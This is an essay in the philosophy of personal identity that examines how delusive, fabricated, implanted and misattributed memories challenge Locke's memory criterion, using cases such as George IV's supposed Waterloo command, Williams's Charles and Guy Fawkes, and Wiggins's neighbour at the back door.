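# False memories and personal identity: delusive, fabricated and implanted memories as a problem for the memory criterion

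## The memory criterion, and the difference between remembering and seeming to remember

The philosophy of personal identity deals with what people are and what it takes for a person to continue existing. Its best-known problem is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls the persistence question. The entry uses the example of pointing to a child in an old class photograph and saying "that's me". The child looks little like you and knows far less, so what makes you that child rather than the one in the next seat? The question concerns numerical identity, that is, whether the child and the adult are one thing or two. When people say that a friend is "not the same person" since her divorce, they mean that her character has changed, which assumes that one woman existed before and after it.

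Most later discussion starts from John Locke's answer in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke defined a person as a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". A person does this through consciousness, so Locke argued in §9 that a person's identity extends back exactly as far as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts. In §10 he restated this by saying that a being is the same self so far as it can call up the idea of a past action with the consciousness it originally had of that action. Identity therefore does not require the same body or the same soul, and Locke compared a change of substance to a change of clothes. He remembered seeing the Thames overflow the previous winter. If he had the same consciousness of having seen Noah's flood, he argued,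 he could no more doubt that he was the self who saw the flood than that he was the self who saw the Thames overflow, and he would be as accountable for what he did then as for what he did a moment ago.

According to the memory criterion, a person now is the same as a past person if and only if the person now remembers that past person's deeds or experiences. The criterion is usually attributed to Locke, but he wrote of "consciousness" where his readers write "memory", and scholars disagree about whether he held it. It combines two claims, that remembering is sufficient for identity and that it is necessary, and either can be false while the other is true.

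- Necessity: if you are the past person, then you remember something that person did or underwent.
- Sufficiency: if you remember something the past person did or underwent, then you are that person.

Forgetting is a problem for the claim that memory is necessary for personal identity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of an old objection, a student pays a library fine, remembers paying it when she is a middle-aged lawyer, and has forgotten it by old age, though she still remembers her legal career. The memory criterion implies that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but that the old woman is not the student. This is impossible because identity is transitive: if x is y and y is z, then x is z. *Personal Identity* (Noonan, 1989) sets out the usual repair, which replaces direct memory with an overlapping chain of memories. The old woman counts as the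 student because she remembers the lawyer's life and the lawyer remembered the student's. Even so, no chain of memories includes some stretches of a person's life, such as last night's dreamless sleep.

False memory is a problem for the claim that memory is sufficient for personal identity. The chain repair does not solve this problem and, if anything, makes it worse, since one false link from you to a stranger would also connect you to everything the stranger remembered.

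The hymn-writer Isaac Watts, an early critic, attacked both claims with one story. The emperor Domitian, at the head of his army, grows so proud that he forgets how he once passed his idle hours killing insects in the palace. One of his soldiers, through some disorder of the brain, imagines that he himself did this and that he was then the emperor. The necessity claim implies that the emperor is not the man who killed the insects, and the sufficiency claim implies that the soldier is, if Watts's "fancied memory" is enough. Watts asked whether there would then be two Domitians on the spot. The obvious reply for a defender of Locke is that the soldier only seems to remember killing the insects.

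### What the word "remember" requires

That reply rests on a fact about ordinary language. Williams (1973), in *Problems of the Self*, pointed out that "remember" works like "know". Anyone who says without irony that Anna remembers the concert implies that the concert took place. If people learn that the band never arrived, they stop saying that she remembers it and say that she thought she did. Williams added that a claim to remember can be wrong, just as a claim to know can.

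An apparent memory is a state that seems to the person who has it to be a memory, whether or not it is one. A genuine memory is an apparent memory that is true and comes from the remembered event in the right way.

The condition about origin is needed because a belief about one's own past can be true without being a memory. Someone who reads in an old diary about a quarrel he has completely forgotten has learned of it again rather than remembered it, even if every word in the diary is accurate. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, accordingly required that a present memory be due to the awareness its owner had of the event at the time, though he admitted that other philosophers disputed whether "due to" here means "caused by". Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, reports a more specific proposal, that we remember an event only to the extent that we retain something with the structure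 of what we recall, and that otherwise we are imagining the event or working it out.

The sufficiency claim can be about either genuine or apparent memory. It is hard to deny if the memory must be genuine. *The Lockean Memory Theory of Personal Identity* quotes John Perry, who thought the claim plausible on that reading, since if he really can remember going to the shop, he must have gone. But the claim is wildly implausible if apparent memory is enough. As Green (1999) wrote in *Circularity objection*, a set of notes for his students, he could then become Napoleon simply by having the right delusions.

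So the defender of the memory criterion should say "genuine", but the criterion then risks being trivial. Williams observed that "remembers doing it" means "remembers himself doing it", which makes it true but uninformative to say that whoever remembers doing a thing is the person who did it. He thought a usable criterion would have to refer to what people claim to remember, but he noted that two people can both claim to remember being the man who did a certain deed single-handed, although they cannot both be him or both correctly remember being him. A reading that is both true and informative is possible, but it takes work to find.

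### Remembering doing something and remembering that it was done

Much of what people remember has no bearing on personal identity. Noonan distinguishes factual memory, which people report in the form "I remember that X did it", from memory of events they witnessed or took part in, which they report as "I remember X's doing it". Remembering that Columbus sailed in 1492, for example, does not make someone Columbus. Psychologists make roughly the same distinction between "semantic" and "episodic" memory.

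A person can remember an event from his own life merely as a fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), a man remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents told him so later. Although he was there, his memory of the visit is of the same kind as his memory that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Shoemaker noticed a similar distinction in how people talk about public events. He remembered hearing the news of Kennedy's assassination, and he was willing to say that he remembered the assassination, although he was nowhere near Dallas. But he would not say that he remembered Kennedy being shot.

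Even remembering an event one witnessed is not enough for Locke's criterion. Williams pointed out that Antony Flew, an earlier critic, had phrased the criterion so that anyone who remembers Y's doing something is Y, but a man can remember his brother joining the army without being his brother. The criterion needs memory of doing the deed, or of undergoing the experience, from the position of the person who did it or underwent it. A false memory matters here when it has that form. For example, someone who seems to remember walking up to the platform and taking a school prize has the kind of state on which Locke rested identity, while someone who only believes, wrongly, that he once won the prize does not.

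### Four kinds of false memory

Apparent memories of this kind go wrong in several ways, and four of them have names here.

A retired clerk describes the season he spent playing for his town's football club, including the goal that won the cup. The team sheets list other men, and his brother remembers sitting beside him in the stand. The clerk's memory is delusive because he holds it firmly, despite the evidence, and it is of something he never did. Philosophers' usual example is George IV, who in old age "remembered" leading troops at Waterloo.

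A woman on a train seems to remember locking her back door. She had meant to lock it and pictured herself doing so while she looked for her keys, but she left it open. Nobody misled her. Her memory is fabricated, meaning that her own mind produced it with no intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a person can imagine an event, later remember the imagined event, and then have to work out where the information came from.

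A man seems to remember falling into a pond at a family picnic when he was four. His elder sister made the story up and told it every Christmas until he could picture the weeds. That memory is implanted, because someone else put it there. Wrong information can also alter someone's memory of an event he really witnessed, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

A misattributed memory differs from the other kinds because the deed really happened, but someone else did it. Shoemaker imagined someone who says "I blushed when Jones made that remark" because he remembers seeing what he took to be his own face redden in a mirror. The face was his identical twin's. His memory of the blush may be complete and accurate, even though he is wrong about who blushed.

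| Kind | Did the deed happen? | Who did it? | How did the memory arise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delusive (the cup-winning goal) | Yes | Another player | Unknown; he keeps it in the face of the evidence |
| Fabricated (the locked door) | No | Nobody | From her own imagining |
| Implanted (the pond) | No | Nobody | From his sister's story |
| Misattributed (the blush) | Yes | The twin | From seeing it, with the wrong person attached |

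These kinds overlap. "Delusive" describes how someone holds a memory, "fabricated" and "implanted" describe where it came from, and "misattributed" describes whose deed it reports. The clerk's memory of the goal is both delusive and misattributed, and it may have begun as a fabrication. The answers in the table also apply to the examples more than to the kinds. Suppose the sister's story was true, and her brother had fallen into the pond and forgotten it by the age of six. What he now seems to remember did happen to him, but his memory comes from her story and not from the fall, so it is true but not genuine. "False memory" is therefore a slightly loose label, covering both memories with false content and memories with the wrong history.

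Shoemaker also thought that misattribution had a limit. The man at the mirror could have mistaken his twin for himself at the time and carried the mistake forward. But if someone remembers shouting from the agent's side, in a full and accurate memory of the incident, then on Shoemaker's account he cannot be wrong only about who shouted. A husband might "remember" telling the joke that his wife told at dinner, with the guests' faces turned towards him. He never saw the table from her chair, so his memory must be wrong about more than who told the joke. This limit holds for people as they are, and Shoemaker went on to ask whether it must hold for every possible rememberer.

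The four kinds weaken the sufficiency claim to different degrees. If apparent memory were enough for identity, the clerk would be the man who scored the goal. This is a counterexample because that man exists and is somebody else. The woman on the train is not a counterexample, because nobody locked the door and so there is no past person for her to be wrongly identical with. A false memory produces a false identity only when it fits something that another person really did. Wholly invented memories count against Locke less directly. A person can seem to recall a deed that never happened, so the experience of recalling is not enough to show that a memory is genuine.

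### What identity consists in, and what is evidence for it

A criterion of identity can be an account of what being the same person consists in, or a way of finding out who is who. Noonan calls these the constitutive and the evidential senses of "criterion". If a burglar left fingerprints just like yours, a court may reasonably conclude that you are the burglar. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, having your fingerprints is not what it is to be you. You could survive the loss of your fingers, and a stranger could turn out to have the same prints. The memory criterion is a claim in the constitutive sense.

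Locke's eighteenth-century critics thought he had confused the evidence for personal identity with what constitutes it. Bishop Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), accepted that consciousness of the past "ascertains" our identity to ourselves, but denied that it makes us the same persons. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid agreed. In a passage reproduced in *Thomas Reid on personal identity*, he wrote that his memory of a conversation twenty years earlier was his evidence that he took part in it, but did not make him the person who did.

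False memories are not a serious problem for Butler and Reid, who treat memory as evidence of identity. Evidence can mislead without changing the facts, as a forged fingerprint can mislead a court about who broke in. If you seem to remember a deed, and somebody really did it, that is still some reason to think it was you. False memories are a harder problem for anyone who holds that identity consists in memory. If having the apparent memory is all there is to being the person who did the deed, then the clerk is not mistaken about the goal, because there is no further fact for him to be mistaken about. To explain how he could be mistaken, the memory theorist has to set conditions that separate genuine memory from apparent memory.

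A rememberer cannot check those conditions by introspection. Williams noted that people ordinarily test a claim to have witnessed something by looking for a record that the claimant was there, or for someone who saw him, and so by tracing his body. A memory theorist can accept this, because how we find out that a memory is genuine is a different question from what makes it genuine. But the answers can diverge only so far. Noonan requires that an account of personal identity not make our identity unknowable, or mysterious in the cases where we ordinarily take ourselves to know it. We ordinarily take ourselves to know what we did yesterday by remembering it, without consulting anyone who saw us.

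## George IV at Waterloo: why seeming to remember cannot be enough

The Battle of Waterloo was fought on 18 June 1815, a few miles south of Brussels. The future George IV, then Prince Regent, spent the day in England. Tillyard's *George IV* (2020) recounts that he had longed to be a soldier, but his father would not let him take a military role or leave the country without permission. According to the Royal Collection Trust's *Napoleonic Wars*, he had no practical military experience, although many people credited him with forming the alliance that beat Napoleon. He was at a dinner party when Major Percy and the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, arrived with the captured French eagles and news of the battle, and he wept as Liverpool read out the list of killed and wounded.

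*George the Fourth* (Leslie, 1926) describes the "strange and delightful delusions" of the king's last months, as he lay dying at Windsor in 1830. He believed at one time that he was thrashing a Brighton butcher, and at another that he was riding a horse called Fleur-de-Lis for the Goodwood Cup. His favourite sickbed memory was of the dragoons charging at Salamanca, one of Wellington's victories in Spain. Leslie adds that Wellington "had long sanctioned" the king's "retrospective command of a division at Waterloo".

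This is weak evidence that the king had a delusion about Waterloo. Leslie was writing almost a century after the king's death, wanted to defend him against his critics, and gives no source for the story. He admits elsewhere that "at times the historian doubts all anecdotes". He lists the Waterloo command among the delusions, but "long" suggests that the king had been making the claim for years before his last illness, and "sanctioned" suggests that Wellington was going along with it.

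The king may have been going along with a joke. He was a gifted mimic. Early in 1828 he told Wellington from under the bedclothes that the Cabinet was defunct, and then did an impression of each minister who had resigned. According to Leslie, he liked to pretend to be afraid of the duke and got what amusement he could out of their meetings. He was also not a truthful man. He once confessed that neither he nor his brothers could speak the truth, and he blamed their mother for teaching them to equivocate. Wellington described telling the king to his face, in a courtier's roundabout way, that his own memory of certain events was different.

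Wellington would have behaved in much the same way whether he was humouring a sick man or putting up with an old joke. The story may also have begun as a joke that the king told until he believed it. If the painting that Art UK lists as *The Duke of Wellington Describing the Field of Waterloo to HM George IV* records a real conversation, the king had Wellington's own description of the battlefield to draw on.

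It matters for the memory criterion which of these is right, because a joke is not an apparent memory. If the king knew he had stayed in England and said otherwise to annoy the duke, he had no apparent memory of commanding anyone, and even the loosest version of the criterion does not make him a general. Williams's talk of what people claim to remember therefore needs care, since a liar can claim anything. A passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The self, part II* is more exact. It describes men who think they are Napoleon and claim to remember losing the battle of Waterloo. The reader is to suppose that these men are sincere and really do seem to remember losing it, even though they do not remember it.

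In the philosophical argument, the king sincerely believes he remembers fighting at Waterloo, whether or not the real George IV believed this. The argument requires only that someone could have an honest but false memory that matches what another person did.

### Flew, Hughes and the wording of the criterion

The king's biography comes up in a dispute between two philosophers about how to read Locke. In *Locke and the Problem of Personal Identity* (1951), Flew took Locke's thesis to be, roughly, that a later person is the same as an earlier person if and only if the later one can remember what the earlier one did. Williams objected that people remember what their brothers did. In *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* (1976), Wiggins made the same objection with other examples. He remembered Hitler's invading Russia, and he remembered Field Marshal Montgomery reminiscing in a speech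 about winning the battle of Alamein. Wiggins wrote that if remembering these things made him either man, it made him both.

In *Personal Identity: A Defence of Locke* (1975), Hughes thought that Locke's theory might need modifying, but not fundamentally, and that the problems raised by Butler and Flew "can be made to disappear". One of his notes cites Leslie's life of the king, at a page very close to the account of the sickbed delusions. Flew replied in *Personal Identity: Offences of the Hughes Defence* (1977). In a rather cross footnote, he asked anyone using his original paper to work from the 1968 revision, which was smoother and had been amended to meet an objection from Williams. He also denied having written the word "Cartesio-Platonist".

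He presumably had in mind the objection about the brother, which an amendment can meet by requiring people to remember doing the deed themselves. But the amendment doesn't help with the king, because he seems to remember giving the orders at Waterloo, which is the kind of memory the amended criterion requires. Whether he counts as the man who gave them depends on whether "remember" covers seeming to remember.

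Treating apparent memory as enough for identity offers a way around Butler's complaint that memory presupposes identity. Wiggins suggested that a follower of Locke could define A's being the same person as B in terms of A's "really or apparently" remembering doing, at a certain time, what B in fact did at that time. The definition does not mention A's awareness of being B, so it does not seem to assume what it is meant to explain. But Wiggins immediately warned that it would run into "obvious and extreme difficulties" of another sort.

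### One man in two places

Suppose the king sincerely seems to remember commanding a division at Waterloo that a general actually commanded. Suppose he also remembers something of that Sunday, which he spent in England. The contradiction then follows in four steps.

1. The king seems to remember commanding the division, and the general is the man who commanded it. If apparent memory is sufficient for identity, the king is the general.
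2. The king also remembers spending that Sunday in England, and the Regent is the man who spent it there. By the same rule, the king is the Regent.
3. If the king is the general, then the general is the king. The general is the king and the king is the Regent, so by transitivity the general is the Regent.
4. On the afternoon of 18 June 1815 the general was on a battlefield near Brussels and the Regent was in England. One man was therefore in two places at once.

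The problem is worse if the general died in the battle, because the man the French killed that afternoon would then be the man who later heard the casualty list at a dinner party and wept.

A defender might reject the argument's second step by suggesting that the old king has forgotten that Sunday completely, so that his only apparent memory of 18 June is the false one. But the chain of overlapping memories, which philosophers introduced to deal with forgetting, still connects him to the Regent. In 1830 he remembers things from his coronation year, and in that year he remembered the summer of 1815. The king is therefore still the Regent, and the contradiction remains. The defender cannot drop the chain, because without it the criterion fails for anyone who has forgotten a day of his life.

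Another way out is to say that the king stopped being the Regent when the delusion took hold, and has been the general ever since. This is consistent, but I doubt anyone would accept it about a man who still knows his doctors, his mistress and his horses, and has one false belief about a battle. It would also mean that a false belief could end one person's life and bring back another's.

The first step does depend on there being a general for the king to be identical with. According to Williams, "the man who did it" picks somebody out only if you can say which action you mean. Only one person can perform a particular action, though any number can witness an event. (When three people fell a tree together, each has felled it with the help of the other two, and that description fits only one of them.) But sometimes you can't pick out the action without first identifying the person. If several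 men are sharpening pencils, you can pick out one sharpening by the colour of the pencil. If several men are dancing the czardas, you may have no way to pick out one dancing except as Josef's, so you have to identify Josef first.

The king's memory could be like either of these. If he seems to remember ordering a certain battalion to hold a certain farmhouse, historians might find the officer who gave that order. If he seems to remember only being in command, several generals fit equally well. It would be arbitrary to identify him with one of them, and identifying him with all of them would make several generals one man. The problem is worse for the charge at Salamanca. If he seemed to remember riding in it, but nothing that set his own ride apart, a whole body of dragoons would fit.

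The king's apparent memory might also match no one's past. If he seems to remember leading a charge that no one led, there is no past person for him to be. Now imagine two kings with exactly the same delusion. In one case, an officer the king has never heard of happened to do exactly what the king imagines, and in the other no officer did. If apparent memory is sufficient for identity, the first king is that officer and the second is merely deluded. Nothing in either king's mind explains this difference, and neither does any connection between him and the battlefield. The difference is a coincidence, and it seems very odd for someone's identity to depend on one.

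### Charles, Robert and Guy Fawkes

A fairer complaint is that the king has one false memory against many thousands of true ones. Wiggins's fuller statement of the criterion requires *sufficient* recollection of a *sufficiency* of what the earlier person did. A defender could use this to set a threshold that one delusion does not reach, so that the criterion would no longer place the king at Waterloo. But this defence works only because he has so few false memories, and Williams had already imagined a man with a full set of them.

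Williams imagined Charles, a quiet, churchgoing man who wakes up one morning loud-mouthed, blasphemous and bullying. Charles claims to remember seeing and doing things he had never mentioned before, and he cannot remember much of what he used to. We ordinarily check such claims by tracing the person's body to the scene, but if Charles's body was there, he is remembering in the ordinary way and there is no puzzle. If it was not, we can only check how well his stories fit the past. Williams supposed that this check goes as well as it possibly could. Everything Charles says points to the life of one man, Guy Fawkes, who took part in the plot to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Charles's claims fit the evidence wherever historians can check them. The rest are plausible, and some of those explain previously unexplained facts.

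Williams argued against saying that Charles is now Guy Fawkes, though he granted that it is very tempting to say so. If such a change could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They could not both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once, and Charles and Robert would be identical with each other. Nor would anything decide which brother was Fawkes and which was merely like him. Williams thought it would be better to say that both have mysteriously become like Fawkes, or know about him by clairvoyance, though he admitted that calling it clairvoyance hardly explains it. If that is the best description of the two brothers, it is hard to see why it is not also the best description of Charles by himself, since his relation to Fawkes is the same whether or not Robert has changed too.

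The king is one man whose apparent memories lead back to two men in the past, while the brothers are two men whose apparent memories lead back to one. Both cases end in contradiction because identity is one to one, whereas one person can seem to remember the deeds of several people, and several people can seem to remember the deeds of one. In the notes from Notre Dame, "many men" think they are Napoleon. If apparent memory were sufficient for identity, they would all be Napoleon, and so they would all be the same man.

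Williams did not claim that his argument was a proof. He saw that someone could accept that neither brother is Fawkes when there are two of them, yet insist that Charles is Fawkes when he has no rival. I think this reply is hard to accept, because Charles would be Fawkes only as long as he was the sole claimant. He could stop being Fawkes overnight because of a change in his brother, without any change in himself. Williams's own answer was that calling Charles "Fawkes" would be empty even if he had no rival. Two men can live in exactly similar houses without living in the same house, but to say that they have the same character is only to say that their characters are exactly similar. Williams thought this was also true of what they seem to remember. He thought that only the body could distinguish being the same person from being exactly similar, and concluded that the idea of personal identity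 has no content if the body is left out.

That conclusion is much stronger than the problem of false memories requires. The brothers show that fitting Fawkes's life, however perfectly, is not the same as being Fawkes. But a memory theorist can agree with that and look for some further link between a rememberer and the deed, which may or may not require the same body. Still, Helm (1979) reported in *Locke's Theory of Personal Identity* that the stronger view was widely held: Locke's theory needed bodily continuity added, either because memory alone is not sufficient or because the concept of memory already depends on the body.

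Williams also noticed that somebody has to know what Fawkes did before Charles's claims can be matched to it. People know because witnesses saw Fawkes, in his one continuous body, doing it. Williams compared the case to a man meeting a platinum blonde who recalls singing at a party and quarrelling with the band. The man can work out that she is the red-haired girl he saw there, although her hair has changed since. In the same way, one might identify Charles with Fawkes without relying on a body. Following the girl would have been harder, though still possible in principle, if she had changed her hair colour during the party, but Williams thought that nobody could follow a Fawkes who kept changing bodies. Somebody must therefore have relied on a body to identify Fawkes in the first place.

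### The neighbour at the back door

The earlier examples involved a dying king and a man who wakes up as a seventeenth-century conspirator, but Wiggins got the same result from an everyday mistake. His example is like that of the woman on the train who wrongly remembered locking her back door, except that in his, somebody else locks it.

He first made the criterion more precise. A later person stands in relation C to an earlier person if the later one has sufficient real or apparent recollection of doing enough of what the earlier one did. Two people stand in relation \*C if they are joined by a chain of one or more such links. P is then the same person as Q if and only if (Q) \*C (P). The chain allows for forgetting, and the word "apparent" avoids assuming identity.

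Wiggins then goes out and leaves his back door unlocked.

- At time *t*2, after he has gone, a well-disposed neighbour slips the latch.
- At *t*3, Wiggins thinks he remembers locking the door.
- At *t*4, he begins to doubt that he locked it, and he remembers having thought at *t*3 that he remembered doing so.

The link from *t*3 back to *t*2 is the mistaken one. Wiggins seems to remember locking the door, and locking the door is what the neighbour did, so (Wiggins at *t*3) \*C (the neighbour at *t*2). The link from *t*4 back to *t*3 is sound. At *t*3 Wiggins thought he had locked the door, and at *t*4 he correctly remembers thinking it, so (Wiggins at *t*4) \*C (Wiggins at *t*3). Together, the two links mean that \*C holds between Wiggins at *t*4 and the neighbour at *t*2, so according to the criterion they are the same person.

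I find it most striking that Wiggins has already begun to correct himself in this example. George IV was still convinced that he had been at Waterloo, but at *t*4 Wiggins is no longer sure that he locked the door. The criterion still makes him identical with the person who did, because he accurately remembers making the mistake, and that memory links him to his earlier self who made it. Wiggins protested that he did not even have what Locke meant by continuity of consciousness with whoever locked the door. The neighbour who locked it ("woman more likely", he thought) remembers her own breakfast, and at breakfast she remembered the day before, and so on back to her childhood, so the chain makes her whole past his. Since identity is symmetrical, she also becomes the man who went out and forgot to lock up, and one person is again in two places, this time at either end of a street.

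Wiggins thought it would make scarcely any difference if the criterion required a vivid memory instead of a vague impression, because anyone describing a counterexample can make the false memory just as vivid. A man could seem to remember locking a door, vividly, stably and in detail, down to the cold of the latch and the cat on the step, even though his neighbour locked it. Requiring vividness would also exclude many genuine memories, since people often remember things they really did only dimly.

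Detail might help in a different way, by making a false memory less likely to fit what happened. The neighbour slipped the latch some time after Wiggins left, whereas Wiggins presumably pictures himself doing it on his way out. A criterion that required an exact match of time, place and manner would therefore reject his memory. It would probably exclude most everyday mistakes, but not a case in which he happens to picture the right hand on the latch at the right minute. That picture would still be faulty, however vivid and accurate, because he would have had it even if the neighbour had stayed indoors.

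## What Locke and Leibniz said about false memory

Locke considered minds that credit themselves with what someone else did. In §13 of his chapter on identity, he asks whether a person could remain the same if one thinking substance replaced another in him. A thinking substance is whatever does a person's thinking. People ordinarily took it to be an immaterial soul, but Boeker's *Locke on Being Self to My Self* explains that Locke thought nobody could prove whether it was material. Locke's answer depends on whether the consciousness of past actions can pass from one thinking substance to another.

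Locke granted that consciousness of a past action could not pass from one thinking substance to another if it were the same thing as the action. But he held that it is "a present representation of a past action", and he knew of no proof that such a representation must be true. The memory might be fabricated, representing something "which really never was", as dreams do while the dreamer believes them. It might also be misattributed, representing an action to a substance "as done by itself" when some other agent did it.

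Locke thought that no one ever remembers another person's action as their own, but the best reason he could give was the goodness of God. God will not, "by a fatal error of theirs", transfer from one creature to another the consciousness that brings reward or punishment with it. The error would be fatal because it could send the innocent to Hell.

Locke's appeal to God's goodness rules out fewer false memories than a memory theorist needs. He relies on it only "as far as the happiness or misery" of God's creatures is at stake. It therefore doesn't cover Wiggins, who seemed to remember locking a door that his neighbour locked, since presumably God wouldn't punish anyone for locking a door. Yet under the memory criterion, his mistake is enough to make him and his neighbour the same person. Locke also mentions only consciousness that God would have to transfer, so his appeal doesn't cover a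 man who talks himself into a false memory.

The end of §13 is harder still, because Locke says there that if the same consciousness can pass from one substance to another, "two thinking substances may make but one person". The guilty substance and the one that receives its consciousness would then belong to the same person, and punishing that person would be just, so it is unclear what God's goodness has to prevent.

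### What "the same consciousness" means

In §16, Locke imagines remembering Noah's flood and seems to let apparent memory settle who he is. Whether he does depends on what he means by "same" when he supposes that he has the same consciousness of having seen the flood as of having seen the Thames overflow. The two can be the same only in kind, by being equally clear and convincing. A deluded man could have both. He "could no more doubt" that he saw the flood than that he saw the Thames overflow, but he would be wrong about the flood.

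Locke makes a different comparison in §10, between a present state and a past one. To be the same self that performed a past action, a being must be able to repeat the idea of that action with "the same consciousness it had of it at first". A false memory fails this test because the person never had the earlier consciousness. But Locke says in §13 that the present consciousness is not the same individual act as the earlier one, so the two must either resemble each other or belong to something that continues between them.

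The German philosopher Leibniz saw that two consciousnesses can be exactly alike without being the same consciousness. He imagined another globe just like Earth, where each of us has a counterpart who looks and feels exactly the same. If exact likeness were enough, each of the hundred million or so pairs would be a single person, which he thought absurd. Noonan points out that this anticipates Williams's argument about Charles and Robert.

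Locke had met a man who was convinced that his soul had been the soul of Socrates, though he held an important post and was considered very rational. Locke denied in §14 that this man was Socrates, since he was not conscious of anything Socrates did or thought. So a delusive belief about being someone is not enough to make a man that person. But Locke added that anyone who finds himself conscious of an action of Nestor, the old king at the siege of Troy, "finds himself the same person with Nestor". He did not explain how to distinguish such a man from one who had only dreamed about Troy.

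Locke's account of memory does not fill the gap either. As Weinberg explains in *The Metaphysical Fact of Consciousness in Locke’s Theory of Personal Identity*, to remember is to revive a perception that the mind once had, together with an "additional Perception" that it has had it before. Remembering therefore depends on a real past perception. But Locke lists only two defects of memory, losing an idea altogether and recalling it too slowly. He does not list the case in which a new idea comes with the sense of having had it before.

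### Whose error is fatal?

Two of Locke's modern critics, Flew and J. L. Mackie, found §13 inconsistent with the rest of his theory. According to Noonan, the usual complaint is that Locke fails to see that his theory already rules out one person's being conscious of another's actions, and then appeals to God to solve a problem the theory should not have. If the critics are right, Locke noticed the problem of false memory but had only a theological answer to it.

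Noonan thinks they are wrong about who is in danger. He takes the "sensible creatures" whom God protects to be thinking substances, not persons. Suppose that one soul commits a theft, and God then moves the consciousness of the theft to a second soul. On Locke's theory, the two souls make up one person, who is a thief. But if that person were punished, the second soul, which now does the thief's thinking, would suffer for a theft it did not commit.

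This reading fits most of §13, which is almost entirely about substances. It fits "sensible creatures" less well, because in §17 Locke describes a self in nearly the same terms, as "sensible or conscious of pleasure and pain". Noonan also has to say that Locke briefly lost his nerve, because if punishment belongs to persons, it should not matter which soul does the thief's thinking. Weinberg lists several others who have defended the passage as consistent, among them Helm and Don Garrett, whose 2003 paper has "Fatal Errors" in its title.

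Weinberg's own solution is that Locke used "consciousness" both for the momentary awareness of oneself thinking and for the continuing self of which one is then aware. She cites §25, where Locke says that the self has existed for "more than one instant", and §23, where he imagines two separate consciousnesses sharing a body, one by day and the other by night. She also cites his comparison of persons with animals. A horse remains the same horse as long as one life continues in it, although its matter changes, and a person remains the same as long as one consciousness continues. If she is right, my past actions are those of this continuing consciousness, and falsely remembering another action does not make it one of them.

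Her best argument is that Locke worried about false memory. If consciousness were only what people take themselves to remember, and it also determined who they are, nothing they remembered could be false, and he would have had nothing to worry about.

Weinberg is wrong about which party is deceived. She holds that it is the consciousness that moves, because it experiences the past of the mind it joins as its own. But Locke wrote that a *substance* has a deed represented to it as its own, and that what moves is the consciousness *of past actions*, so the memories seem to move too. They certainly do in §15, where a prince's soul takes the consciousness of his princely life into a cobbler's body. Mackie thought that §13 was inconsistent with that story. Weinberg admits some tension in the text, and thinks the day-and-night man may be her hardest case, because Locke seems to equate the man's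 lack of consciousness with forgetting.

Her reading does give Locke a condition for genuine memory, but one that explains little. She argues that he did not have to explain the continuing consciousness, just as he did not have to explain what the life of an animal consists in. On her reading, George IV's consciousness was not at Waterloo, and God could confirm this, but there is no account of why it was not there.

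Weinberg reports that Kenneth Winkler took Locke's remark in §26 that a person "owns and imputes to itself past actions" to give the self a "certain authority over its own constitution". If that authority had no limits, a man who sincerely owned to a murder committed by a stranger would be the murderer. The fatal error would then have to lie in punishing him, but it is hard to see why punishing him would be wrong if the deed were his. Locke's words "what it never did" also require a fact about who did the deed, which owning to it cannot change. Winkler himself saw in §13 a hint that consciousness has a foundation God may know better than we do, which would put a "wedge between the real self and the self I take myself to be".

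Gideon Yaffe, whose view Weinberg also describes, held that facts about who is the same person as whom just are facts about who justly answers for whose acts. On this view, a false memory of murder does not make someone the murderer, since nobody deserves punishment for a stranger's crime. But the obvious reason this person does not deserve punishment is that they are not the murderer, and Yaffe cannot give that reason because he explains identity in terms of just punishment.

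Strawson (2015), in *‘The Secrets of All Hearts’*, denies that Locke meant memory by "consciousness" and stresses that concern for oneself always accompanies consciousness. He holds that nothing can fall within the consciousness of more than one person. The king therefore cannot be conscious of giving the general's orders, however well he seems to remember giving them. Strawson also disagrees with Garrett about the Nestor case, saying that a person owns past actions only as far as his present consciousness reaches them. If so, even a mistake about the latch would not make the neighbour's childhood Wiggins's own.

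Concern cannot show which memories are genuine, though. Strawson suggests that if someone knows he did something but can no longer remember doing it, his still feeling responsible may show that he is conscious of it in the required way. But people can feel just as responsible for things they never did.

Newman avoids the difficulty by reading Locke as explaining when people *judge* themselves to be the same as someone earlier, not when they *are* the same. Judgements can be wrong, so Locke could accept false memories without contradicting himself. This reading fits Locke's phrases "could no more doubt" and "finds himself" very well, but it does not fit the start of §16, where he says that anything conscious of a present action and a past one "is the same person to whom they both belong". It would also mean that Locke never held the memory criterion as an account of what identity consists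 in, and that Butler and Reid were attacking a view he did not hold.

Noonan's reading probably fits the wording of §13 best, but it is little use to a memory theorist. If only substances can be deceived, Locke has not explained how a *person* can be wrong about what he did, and people are often wrong about that. God's goodness gives believers a reason to expect no false memories of damnable deeds, but it does not explain what makes a memory false.

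### Leibniz on near and distant memory

Leibniz replied to Locke in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a commentary in dialogue form that he wrote in about 1704. It did not appear until 1765, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity*. Leibniz agreed with Locke that memory can deceive. He thought that a memory across an interval can be wrong, and that such errors have natural causes, but that the memory of what was happening immediately before cannot naturally be wrong.

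Leibniz argued that even a report of one's present thoughts relies on very short memory. By the time someone says that he is thinking about a triangle, the thought is already just past. If he could be wrong about that, he could not be certain of what he was thinking, and Leibniz concluded that no truth of fact would be certain either. Errors about outer things have intelligible causes, but Leibniz could find no cause except God's omnipotence for an error about something so immediate. He also wrote that a person who senses himself to be the same "presupposes a real identity" from each moment to the next, in a passage that Ayers quotes as an earlier version of Butler's objection.

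Leibniz was much less trusting of memories of distant deeds. He noted that some people take what they dreamt for something that happened, and that a person who tells an invented story often enough can end up believing it. George IV may have convinced himself in this way that he had fought at Waterloo. Leibniz thought such a false belief could cause a person a good deal of trouble, but could not make him liable to punishment unless something else confirmed it. He also thought a man could be accountable for something he had forgotten if there was independent evidence that he did it.

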